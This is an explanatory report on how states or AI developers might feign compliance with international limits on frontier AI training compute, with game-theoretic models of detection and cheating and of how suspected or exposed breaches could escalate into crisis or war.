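# Feigned compliance with limits on frontier AI: how it could destabilise relations between states, and how it could be detected

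## What limits on frontier AI exist, and what counts as pretending to comply?

Feigned compliance with a limit on frontier AI means claiming to obey the limit while knowingly breaking it or deceiving the people who check it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build most of them. Some researchers and politicians want governments to agree on limits to what these companies may build, because they fear systems that people can no longer control and what a state might do with a decisive lead. A government that suspects its rival of secretly building what both agreed not to build has a reason to do the same, or to attack before the rival finishes. No treaty limiting frontier AI is in force, so most of what anyone knows about cheating on one comes from draft agreements, engineering estimates and the history of older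 arms treaties.

### How a limit on compute works

Most of the draft agreements limit computing power, or compute. Developers build a model in a training run, in which a large number of specialised chips process a huge body of data and adjust the model's weights, the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves, until it performs well. They usually then add some post-training, a shorter phase that improves the model at particular kinds of work. Everyday use of the finished model is called inference. The same chips can do all of this, so an observer can't tell which of these a building full of them is being used for just from the fact that they are there.

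Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes a trillion trillion of these operations. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Stocks of hardware are usually measured in H100-equivalents, each the amount of hardware that performs like one Nvidia H100 AI chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, puts the power draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts.

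An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and a well-run job might sustain 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days.

A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which an activity must be declared, licensed or stopped. Using one is practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that very few firms can make. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them. Inspectors can count chips and follow them from the factory, but they have no comparable way to measure how dangerous a model is before someone has built it.

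Compute is still only a proxy for capability, and the relationship between the two changes over time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities. They also expect better algorithms and data to make models trained at any given scale more capable each year. A fixed cap therefore permits more powerful systems over time, unless the parties lower it or restrict research as well. The draft treaty would ban research that advances towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) or makes the agreement harder to verify.

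### Four proposed caps

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found compute thresholds in four. One is the draft by Scher and colleagues. The other three, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The last column of the table below uses the rough arithmetic above.

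| Proposal | Training banned above | Approval or licence needed above | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | 1 month |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 8 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 8 years |

Two existing models fall within the thousandfold gap between the lowest and the highest cap. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to train either again, while Al Ramiah and colleagues would allow both. Their total training compute is also too low to require a licence from Miotti's or Aguirre's regulators.

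The drafts also differ in their other limits. Miotti and colleagues would cap the speed of computing systems at 10^19 FLOP/s and Aguirre at 10^20, which correspond to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at full speed. At those speeds, reaching 10^27 FLOP would take about three years of uninterrupted work under Miotti's limit and about four months under Aguirre's. Scher and colleagues would prohibit keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply well beyond the large AI companies. Sixteen chips working alone would need about 18 days to reach the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring begins, and five years to reach the level that is banned. Scher and colleagues would also cap post-training at 10^23 FLOP.

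Scher and colleagues defend their low cap of 10^24 as caution, since a cap set too high could fail catastrophically. But a low cap is also much harder to police. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that when a violation needs less compute, more actors can commit one, and the facilities they need become harder to tell from ordinary buildings.

### What governments have agreed

As of early December 2026, no known international agreement caps the compute or capability of frontier AI. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI. On 25 September, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, using President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council confirmed it the next day as the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments also announced a communication channel for AI incidents.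 ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, and neither quoted passage sets any limits.

The channel is still mostly a plan. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would call for its use. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. He said each government would first need a domestic system requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. It is unclear whether either side would use the channel to raise a suspicion of cheating. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September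 results might already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included this understanding.

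Bessent's first phrase covers every military decision and his second only major actions, and he did not define "major" or "involved". The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua, the state news agency, as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that, nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Because the understanding concerns the use of AI in war, a state could keep it faithfully and still train a model of any size. Bessent saw no conflict between the understanding and the race for better systems, and the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met.

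Trump has since sounded both more and less open to going further. In *Bessent*, an Epoch Times story, Frudd (2026) quotes him as saying that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes". VOA reports that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The US and China have not issued a joint text since then.

In the most recent initiative, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he wanted the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to adopt a "Manchester compact" on AI at its summit on 27–28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the four safeguards he proposed, which are human control over AI systems, openness from developers about risks and incidents, assessment by independent experts, and public benefit, but not a compute cap. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων»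 για το AI*, in which the Greek news site Enikos relays Politico's reporting, adds that few people know what form the compact would take, that it would need American and Chinese consent, and that Britain would probably make no substantive move when it takes over the G20 presidency in Miami in December. Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* reports a recent setback in United Nations talks on a narrower subject, a binding treaty for autonomous weapons.

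Domestic laws and firms' own promises restrain some developers, but they create no obligations between states. For example, Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic promised on 30 November to delay training its next model by at least six weeks.

So at present, states have very few limits they could pretend to comply with. The Shenzhen understanding comes closest, but it has no text and no means of checking compliance, so an accusation of cheating would fail over the question of what the two leaders had promised. The forms of deception below assume a more precise agreement. The hypothetical examples use the rules that Scher and colleagues drafted: no training above 10^24 FLOP, official monitoring of training from 10^22 FLOP, and every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents kept in a monitored facility.

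### Six forms of conduct

*Hiding a project* means developing AI at a site the other parties do not know about. For example, a defence ministry might buy 5,000 chips before the treaty takes effect, install them under a military base, leave the base off its declaration and train models there. Koopmanschap and Barten call such equipment hidden capacity. They argue that if nobody finds it, inspectors will monitor only the compute each party chooses to show.

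*Filing false declarations* means lying about what happens in a data center that inspectors already know about, so the operator needs no secret facility. A company might report a training run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP when its chips performed 3 × 10^24, or record the run as inference for customers.

*Diverting declared chips* means using registered hardware for work that the inspectors have not approved. The operator can move the chips, for example by writing off 2,000 of them as defective and shipping them to another site, or leave them in their racks and run a forbidden job between inspections. A diversion nearly always needs a false declaration to cover it, so the two will often occur together. They still need different checks, because a register of serial numbers may expose missing chips without revealing a false workload record.

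*Showing testers a weaker model* matters where an agreement depends on what models can do, as Burnham's plan for independent assessment would. A developer gives evaluators an earlier version, or the current one without the tools and long working time that make it so capable, and keeps the full system for its own staff. It may do this while reporting its compute accurately.

Few people would dispute that anyone who knowingly does any of these things while claiming to comply is feigning compliance. The remaining two are harder to classify.

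A laboratory could *keep the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose* by splitting its training into five runs. It would stop the first at 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the cap, then train the same model further in four more runs of the same size, calling each a new run. Each run would be legal on paper, but together they would use 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1 took. The separate cap on post-training would prevent this, provided that inspectors classed the later runs as post-training. A firm might also spread its chips over hundreds of rooms, sixteen to a room, and connect them by cable.

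*Preparing a breakout while still compliant* means getting ready to pass the limit faster than others could respond. A state keeps all its chips in monitored halls and trains nothing forbidden, but it collects data, perfects its code on small permitted runs, adds spare power and plans how to expel the inspectors. If the halls hold 100,000 H100s, a training run would pass 10^24 FLOP about seven hours after the inspectors left, but would take more than nine months to reach 10^27. The value of this preparation therefore depends heavily on how much compute a decisive advantage requires, which nobody knows.

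The dispute over both is partly legal. A party that has stayed under every numerical limit can say that it agreed only to the numbers. Its rival will answer that the limits were meant to stop a certain kind of system, and that the party is building one. Each side can cite the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires states to perform treaties in good faith and to interpret them by their ordinary meaning, in the light of their object and purpose. Breakout preparation is also hard to prove, because any country with a thriving AI industry would have spare power, good engineers and efficient code. Only intention distinguishes a state that is keeping its options open from one that plans to break the limits.

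Drafters can settle some of these cases in advance by turning an agreement's purpose into an explicit rule. Under a research ban like the one Scher and colleagues propose, work on more efficient training methods could be a violation even if the compute accounts show no breach. Without such a rule, the most defensible reading is that neither form is feigned compliance unless the party also deceives someone, for instance by telling inspectors that the five runs produced five unrelated models. Such lawful conduct can still frighten a rival as much as a breach would.

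### What is not pretending

A state that announces it is leaving an agreement and then trains whatever it likes has not deceived the other parties, who know from the day of the announcement that it no longer accepts the limits. It may still be as dangerous as a state that cheats, and a prepared breakout may well end with such an announcement.

Feigning compliance requires knowing that one is not complying, so honest errors don't count. An engineer can miscount the operations in a run, and a government can miss a data center that a private firm never reported to it. Governments would be likely to miss some data centers in a treaty's first years. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million AI chips would remain unaccounted for even after investigators had traced all the chips they could to their owners, so a first national inventory could be badly wrong even if nobody had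 lied.

A party may also comply but be unable to prove it. Even if American and Chinese commanders keep a person involved in every decision that the Shenzhen understanding covers, neither government has an agreed way to show this to the other. Their compliance is unverified, a term that covers both true and false claims. A state may also refuse inspectors to protect military secrets unrelated to the treaty, and from outside, its refusal looks the same as that of a state with a hidden project.

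## When does a party gain by pretending to comply?

A government that could hide a breach still has to decide whether the breach is worth the risk. Game theorists model such a decision by assigning a payoff to each combination of choices, and an agreement between two rivals needs only four payoffs. The values below and all results derived from them are illustrative. They show how the parts of the decision are related and are not estimates about the United States or China.

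| Payoff | What happens | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| T | The party breaks out and its rival does not respond in time | 100 |
| C | Both sides keep the limit | 60 |
| R | Both sides race openly | 40 |
| S | The party keeps the limit while its rival breaks out | 0 |

Payoffs in this order create a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides prefer joint restraint to a race, but each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. If neither could ever detect a breach, both would race and get 40 instead of 60.

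### The temptation to cheat

Let d be the chance that the rival detects a breach in time to respond, and suppose that it responds by abandoning the agreement and racing. Let P be any further penalty, such as sanctions. A cheat then gets T with probability 1 − d and R − P with probability d. Honesty pays at least as well when

C ≥ (1 − d)T + d(R − P), which rearranges to d ≥ (T − C) / (T − R + P).

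The numerator is how much more a party gains from a successful breakout than from cooperation. The denominator is that gain plus the loss from a failed breakout. With the values in the table, the party gains 40 if it succeeds and loses 20 if it fails, so d must be at least 40/60, or 0.67. A penalty of 20 doubles the loss from failure and lowers the required d to 40/80, or 0.50.

If a breakout brings a lasting monopoly, the requirement is much harder to meet. With T at 300 and no penalty, d must reach 0.92. A penalty of 20 lowers that only to 0.86. Bringing it back to 0.50 would take a penalty of 220, eleven times the difference in payoff between restraint and racing. It's hard to imagine imposing a sanction that large on a nuclear-armed state.

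Some of the people involved talk as though T were very large. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". A Lawfare essay calls the race misguided but describes the possible prize as unassailable military dominance and the possible result of coming second as annihilation, which would mean a very high T and a very low S.

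The chance of detection, d, is easy to overstate. If analysts work out from satellite photographs that a rival trained a forbidden model a year ago, they have found a violation, but too late for it to count toward d. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a regime's overall chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part, because a rational violator will go where inspectors are least likely to look. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of spotting a false report from a declared data center but only a 40 per cent chance of finding a hidden one, d would be about 0.40. This assumes that hiding a data center costs little more than lying about one, and that the violator doesn't spread small breaches over several routes.

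AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more hopeful, and argues that inspectors working alongside a laboratory's own staff could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. This may well be true in buildings the inspectors can enter.

### Why an honest party might leave, or start cheating

Even a party willing to keep the limit has to worry that its rival won't. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports that an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the US would consider pausing frontier AI if the risks became intolerable. He said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

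Let q be the party's estimate of the chance that its rival is cheating. If it stays and the rival is honest, it gets C. If the rival is cheating, it gets R when it finds out in time and S when it does not. It should stay only while

(1 − q)C + q[dR + (1 − d)S] ≥ R.

With the illustrative values and no monitoring, the party leaves once it puts the chance that its rival is cheating, q, above one in three. It tolerates a q of up to 0.50 at d = 0.5, and up to 0.83 at d = 0.9. Good monitoring keeps an honest party in the agreement, even if it deters no one, because it reduces the loss from trusting a rival that cheats.

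The leading country may tolerate less suspicion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that cooperation may be unnecessary if strong export controls on chips and tight security around model weights preserve the American lead. In the game, a leader with that alternative has a higher R. Raising R from 40 to 50 increases the detection chance needed to keep the leader honest from 0.67 to 0.80, and lowers the suspicion it will tolerate at d = 0.9 from 0.83 to 0.67.

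The party can also stay in and cheat instead of leaving. If the rival is cheating too, the two are in effect racing and the party gets about R. If the rival is honest, the party faces the same gamble as any other cheat. With no penalty, honesty becomes the better choice at d = 0.67 for a party that suspects nothing, at 0.71 for one that puts q at 0.2, and at 0.80 for one that puts q at 0.5. A state with no wish to dominate anyone could therefore start a hidden project as insurance. It would have little reason to withdraw openly first, because without a penalty for deception, the worst outcome of secret cheating is the same race that withdrawal would start.

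### A response time that shrinks

So far d has been a fixed number. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how it changes during a long pause. His model has two countries, a leader and a follower whose AI is six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods, which at first supplies 81 per cent of its progress. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to copy, so if it broke the pause on the first day it would need 12 months, rather than six, to reach the level at which the leader had stopped. The leader would have those 12 months to find out and restart its own programme.

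Both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity, because of diminishing returns, doubles every twelve. On these assumptions, a follower that waits a year before cheating needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that waits two years needs 5.7. The capability gap does not change during the wait, so anyone watching only the models would think the leader was as safe as before.

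In the model, governments make decisions at review dates. At each one, the leader proposes a level of monitoring and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, the two race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then either pauses or secretly advances. Evidence of a secret advance turns up at random, at an average rate that depends on the level of monitoring. If it turns up in time, the other country restarts and the two race. If it comes too late, the breakout is final, and the cheat keeps T while the victim is left with S, with no later punishment or bargaining.

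Gan sets C, T, R and S at 2.5, 3.2, 1.0 and 0.6. The formula above then gives a required detection chance of 0.7/2.2, or 0.32. That is less than half of 0.67, because a successful breakout now gains only 0.7 while a failed one loses 1.5. The required chance stays at 0.32 throughout the pause, but inspectors have less and less time to achieve it.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings needed per month | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs (a race is worth 1.0) |
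|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At the start, a system that took 31 months on average to catch a violation would be enough to deter one. By month 24, it would have to catch violations in 15 months on average, and paying for that would leave both countries worse off than racing. They become indifferent between racing and paying for the system at month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither government would think it worth the cost.

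That date depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. The date falls to month 10.9 either if the leader needs two months to restart after a finding or if compute doubles every three months. A verified commitment by both sides to do the same safety research makes cooperation more valuable and extends the date to month 25.5. Gan took the follower's lag, its catch-up time and the level of risk from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, where they are a forecasting group's judgments, and he chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost himself. He describes the dates as conditional on these inputs, not as estimates of how long a treaty would last.

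The direction of the effect is much more credible than the predicted month, because it depends only on research capacity growing while capability stands still. In this model, a treaty that also froze the chips available for research would stop the effect from growing, which is a strong reason to limit hardware along with training. The result matters for AI Futures Project's own plan for a pause from 2035 to 2040, which is more than three times as long as Gan's central case could support.

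Even where Gan's agreement deters cheating, a country that did try to break out would succeed 68 per cent of the time at the minimum level of monitoring. Cutting that to 10 per cent would take about 0.19 findings a month at the start of the pause, roughly three and a half times what either country would agree to pay for. Governments might accept even less monitoring than the model predicts, because it includes only the money spent on monitoring and not the secrets that inspection may expose. Each country would also still race if it expected the other to, however good the monitoring.

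### Whether racing defeats itself

All of this assumes that a party gains more from an unanswered breakout than from mutual restraint. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) disputes this. It accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and well informed. These two beliefs lead people to favour an American race to superintelligence, but the paper argues that they make racing disastrous. A rival that expected permanent defeat might attack before the project was finished. A system able to overwhelm every army on Earth would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and it would probably have developed too fast for them to learn how to keep control. If they did control it, the few people in charge would have enough power to end democracy at home.

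On this view the game is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, in which a state defects only because it fears that the other will. Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for defecting alone, 1 for a race and 0 for restraint while the other defects. A state with these payoffs does worse by cheating on a rival that complies, so detection isn't needed to deter it. It would keep to the limit unless it thought the chance of its rival cheating was above eight in nine. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification can be far from perfect and still be enough, and that an agreement would need little enforcement.

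Another of their examples shows how fear alone can start a race. Suppose the American government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. A government concerned above all with survival will go ahead. If verification lowered its estimate of the chance that China will build one to below 10 per cent, the same government would hold back.

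The weak point in Katzke and Futerman's argument is the payoff for defecting alone. A party with a secret project is better off than one in an open race, because its rival will not attack something it doesn't know about and its developers can take their time over safety if nobody else is racing. Katzke and Futerman answer that such a project would be nearly impossible to hide, given its data centers, power use, supply chains and staff. That may be true, but it means that their case depends on a high d after all. They acknowledge in a footnote that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or if better algorithms greatly reduced its scale.

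A more dangerous race also makes the threat to respond to cheating less credible. In the first example, lowering R from 40 to 10 cuts the required detection chance from 0.67 to 0.44, but this helps only while the victim would rather race than fall behind. In a version of Gan's game where a race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even after discovering the breakout. A follower that knows this has nothing to fear from detection. Safety research makes a race more survivable, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months of the pause, but the agreement lasts only until month 10.4. If a race has a 28 per cent risk of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the first day, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lapses almost immediately. Great danger is therefore a good reason for restraint only if a state that breaks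 the limit alone would also face it.

### How much the first defector gains

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, allow for some temptation and ask how large a head start an agreement can survive. They give joint cooperation a value of 1, and both defeat and catastrophe a value of 0. Winning is worth V, a race ends in catastrophe with probability k, and the state that defects first goes on to win with probability w if there is no catastrophe. Defection does not pay as long as

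V × (1 − k) × w < 1.

With V at 1.5 and k at 0.1, the agreement is stable while w stays below 0.74, so a state would gain by defecting only if its odds of winning were about three to one or better. The value of k is based partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and is adjusted upwards for a world without coordination. If V rises to 2, so that winning is worth twice as much as cooperating, the threshold for w falls to 0.56, barely better than a coin toss.

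Fast detection keeps w close to one half, because the other side starts racing almost at once. Aarne and Petrie conclude that the most stable agreement is the one in which the first defector gains least. By that standard, they favour chips that only report what they are doing over chips that refuse forbidden work. A state that secretly found a way around the refusal could race ahead while its rival's chips were still locked, whereas a rival whose chips only report can respond immediately. Gan's figures also show the value of a fast response, since each month of delay in restarting shortens his agreement by about four months. Aarne and Petrie make an exception for cases where a few hours of forbidden computing would be enough for a decisive advantage, which they think unlikely.

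A country that is already ahead might not join. If it had an 80 per cent chance of winning, racing would be worth 1.08 on the paper's central values, slightly more than cooperating. The country behind could make up the difference by offering concessions.

Their model probably makes the agreement look somewhat better than it is, as they concede, because it treats conquest by a rival as no better than extinction. If defeat is given a value of 0.3 rather than 0, the limit on w falls from 0.74 to 0.68.

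### Who decides, and what they know

These models treat a government as one person with one set of payoffs. Trump opposes global rules, but VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A change of majority could alter America's payoffs during an agreement. Leaders also don't suffer all the harm their decisions cause. Katzke and Futerman count concentration of power as a danger to the state, but the few people who would hold that power might see it as a benefit.

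Companies have their own payoffs, and their governments may not know what they are doing. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, note that no US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and that China divides oversight among several ministries and agencies. A firm could deceive its own government and so put an honest state in breach. According to the Center for American Progress, Anthropic has said that the world would benefit from a verifiable mechanism for coordinated pacing, and OpenAI's chief scientist has also favoured coordinating to slow down. Such statements show that a company prefers C to R, but not whether it prefers T to C, which determines whether it cheats.

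Nobody knows the rival's payoffs either. Suppose d is 0.8. A rival that values a breakout at 100 will comply and one that values it at 300 will cheat, but they may look identical from outside. The honest party's q is therefore a guess about which of them it faces. Gan avoids another difficulty by assuming that every finding is true and public. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state one time in ten, honesty is worth less, and the required detection chance in the first example rises from 0.67 to 0.70. With the penalty of 20, it rises from 0.50 to 0.55, because innocent states sometimes incur the penalty too.

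The most important assumption is that a short lead can be decisive. Gan finds that a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that does nothing for the full 36 months of the pause. The leader is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Breaking out would then benefit the follower only if it could use its temporary lead to gain a lasting advantage. Between two equally capable countries, Gan's agreement cannot start if a six-month lead is decisive. It can last until month 12.4 if a lead must be twelve months to be decisive, and until month 22.8 if it must be eighteen.

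## How could pretended compliance lead to a crisis or a war?

The payoff models end in a race or a successful breakout and leave out the use of force. Pretended compliance, or suspicion of it, could lead to a crisis in four ways. A breakout may catch an honest state unprepared. Two honest states may frighten each other into abandoning their agreement. Exposing a real breach may restart the race with less trust than before. And a state that fears permanent inferiority may sabotage or attack a project it suspects. The evidence for all four comes from theory, analogy and a few exercises in which people played out an AI crisis, and the worked numbers are illustrative.

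### A breakout that nobody expected

Suppose two states adopt the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but only the first complies. Its laboratories stop large training runs, its engineers move to other work, and after a year of clean inspections its intelligence services turn to other priorities. The second state opens its declared data centers to inspectors while training a forbidden model at a hidden base. The first state is reassured by each clean report from the declared sites, though the reports contain no information about the base. Eventually the second state has a system far beyond the treaty's limit. It might announce this and make demands, or say nothing and use the system to break into its rival's military networks.

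For this to happen, the hidden project has to be big enough to matter and stay undetected for long enough. A base with 5,000 H100s would pass the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about six days but would need some 19 months to reach 10^26, and the honest state could find it at any point in between. The honest state also has to be slow to restart, and the cheating state has to turn its lead into a lasting advantage before the other catches up. If it can't, the honest state will be behind but still able to compete.

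Governments sometimes miss AI advances even when the developer has no treaty to evade. Jason Ross Arnold writes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. He also thinks a state that feared sabotage might spread false information to understate its progress.

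Learning of a breakout a few weeks beforehand may be more dangerous than learning of it afterwards, when a state may have no useful military option left. A state with a few weeks' warning still has such an option but will soon lose it, which may push it to attack.

### Two honest states that cannot prove it

A crisis can start even if both states keep the limit. Neither can show the other that it has no hidden project, so each prepares in case the other has one. One builds spare power stations and moves chips to a hardened site. The other sees this, wonders what the site is for, and does something similar. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own safety makes another feel less safe.

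Suspicion can grow quickly in this way. Suppose an honest state puts the chance that its rival is cheating at 0.20. It then discovers a large amount of spare power, which a cheat would certainly build and an honest state would build half the time. Its estimate should rise to 0.33, and a second sign of the same strength should raise it to 0.50. In the prisoner's dilemma with no monitoring, a state leaves the agreement once its estimate passes one in three, so the first discovery brings it to that threshold and the second takes it past. Its rival may be making the same calculation about the precautions the first state has taken in response.

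Experts disagree about how to interpret some of these precautions. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Michael Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure so that no rival could expect to destroy it in a first strike. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) warn that a rival could see hardening as a drastic escalation. They would take hardening combined with a refusal of transparency as confirmation of belligerent intentions. A government that followed Mazarr's advice in good faith could therefore produce much of the evidence that Hendrycks and Khoja would treat as a sign of belligerence. If an agreement required states to declare their chips, hiding them would itself be a breach.

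A crisis or war can start this way only if precautions look the same whether or not the state taking them is honest, and if governments don't realise they are partly reacting to each other. This is less likely when a precaution clearly can't help anyone train a model, such as anti-aircraft guns around a declared data center.

### Exposure of a real breach

A correct finding by inspectors could also lead to a crisis. Suppose they find the hidden base and the deceived government publishes the evidence. Its legislature then demands a response, and its laboratories resume the training they had stopped. The state that cheated has nothing left to hide, so it speeds up its own work. Other members see two great powers racing and leave the agreement too.

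The new race would probably be worse than the one before the agreement. At the growth rate in Gan's model, a race that restarts after a two-year pause begins with sixteen times as much compute as when the pause began. Trust is also harder to restore. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that sees a 40 per cent chance of cheating will stay in an agreement if its inspectors have a 25 per cent chance of catching a breach in time. If the exposure of cheating raises its estimate to 90 per cent, it will demand a 94 per cent chance of catching a breach in time before it signs again.

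A discovered breach leads to a crisis or a war only if the evidence is public, or at least too widely known for the two governments to settle the matter in private. The victim must also prefer a race to falling behind, and there must be no lesser penalty that both sides would accept. Finding a small breach early could strengthen an agreement by showing that the monitoring works. If the breach is found late, the victim learns both that its rival is ahead and where the project is.

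### Why a state might attack

War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so there is nearly always a peaceful settlement that both would prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. One is that states know their own strength and resolve better than others do, and have incentives to misrepresent them. Another is the commitment problem, which arises when a state cannot bind itself to keep a bargain that it will later be strong enough to break.

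Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and a war would do each of them damage worth 10. Fighting is then worth 40 to each, so both would do better with an even split. Now suppose that one state's chance of winning will rise to 90 per cent next year. It could then get 80 by fighting, so it would leave its rival 20 at most. The rival can get 40 by fighting now. The rising state would gladly promise its rival a permanent half share to avoid a war, but nothing would hold it to that promise next year. The rival attacks because the coming shift in power, worth 40, is larger than the combined damage of 20 that a war would do to both states.

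Fearon's logic fits a state whose rival is about to complete a superintelligence, but such power shifts result from a decision to arm, which a threatened rival can try to influence. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro model one state that chooses whether to invest in weapons and another that chooses whether to strike first. If the investment is fully visible and the threat of attack is credible, peace holds, because the first state knows it would be attacked before it could benefit. If the investment might go unnoticed, the first state is tempted to arm in secret and finish before its rival can respond. The rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence, sometimes at a state that is not arming, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. The model also shows that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against states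 that are not arming.

A large training run is the kind of investment Debs and Monteiro describe. By their reasoning, a lead in AI is much less likely to cause a war when rivals can see who is building what.

### Promising restraint

A state on the way to a decisive lead could try to calm its rivals by promising not to misuse that lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) models such a promise as a game between State A, in practice the United States, and a rival, State B. State A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, while State B has only an estimate. State A first chooses a signal. After seeing it, State B decides whether to attack at once or wait. If State B waits, State A acquires a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way indefinitely, and then chooses whether to use that advantage against State B.

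In the version where State A ties its hands, the signal is a penalty, m, that it suffers only if it breaks its promise. The usual example is loss of reputation. Each side loses c in an early war. If State A uses its advantage, State B loses V_B, which is greater than c. An aggressive State A gains V_D from doing so, while a restrained one gains nothing.

| What happens | Payoff to State A | Payoff to State B |
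|---|---|---|
| State B attacks early | −c | −c |
| State A uses its advantage | V_D − m if aggressive, −m if restrained | −V_B |
| State A does not use its advantage | 0 | 0 |

If V_D is 100 and the penalty is 60, an aggressive government will make the same promise as a restrained one, wait until it is strong, then break its word and gain 40, so State B learns nothing from the promise. If the penalty is 100 or more, even an aggressive government keeps its word, and State B can safely wait without learning which type it faces. In the basic model, therefore, a promise works only by changing what an aggressive government would do. Patell and Guest find one exception. A promise reveals a government's type if an aggressive government is so afraid of leaving its advantage unused that it prefers an immediate war, and if the penalty exceeds V_D by at least the cost of that war.

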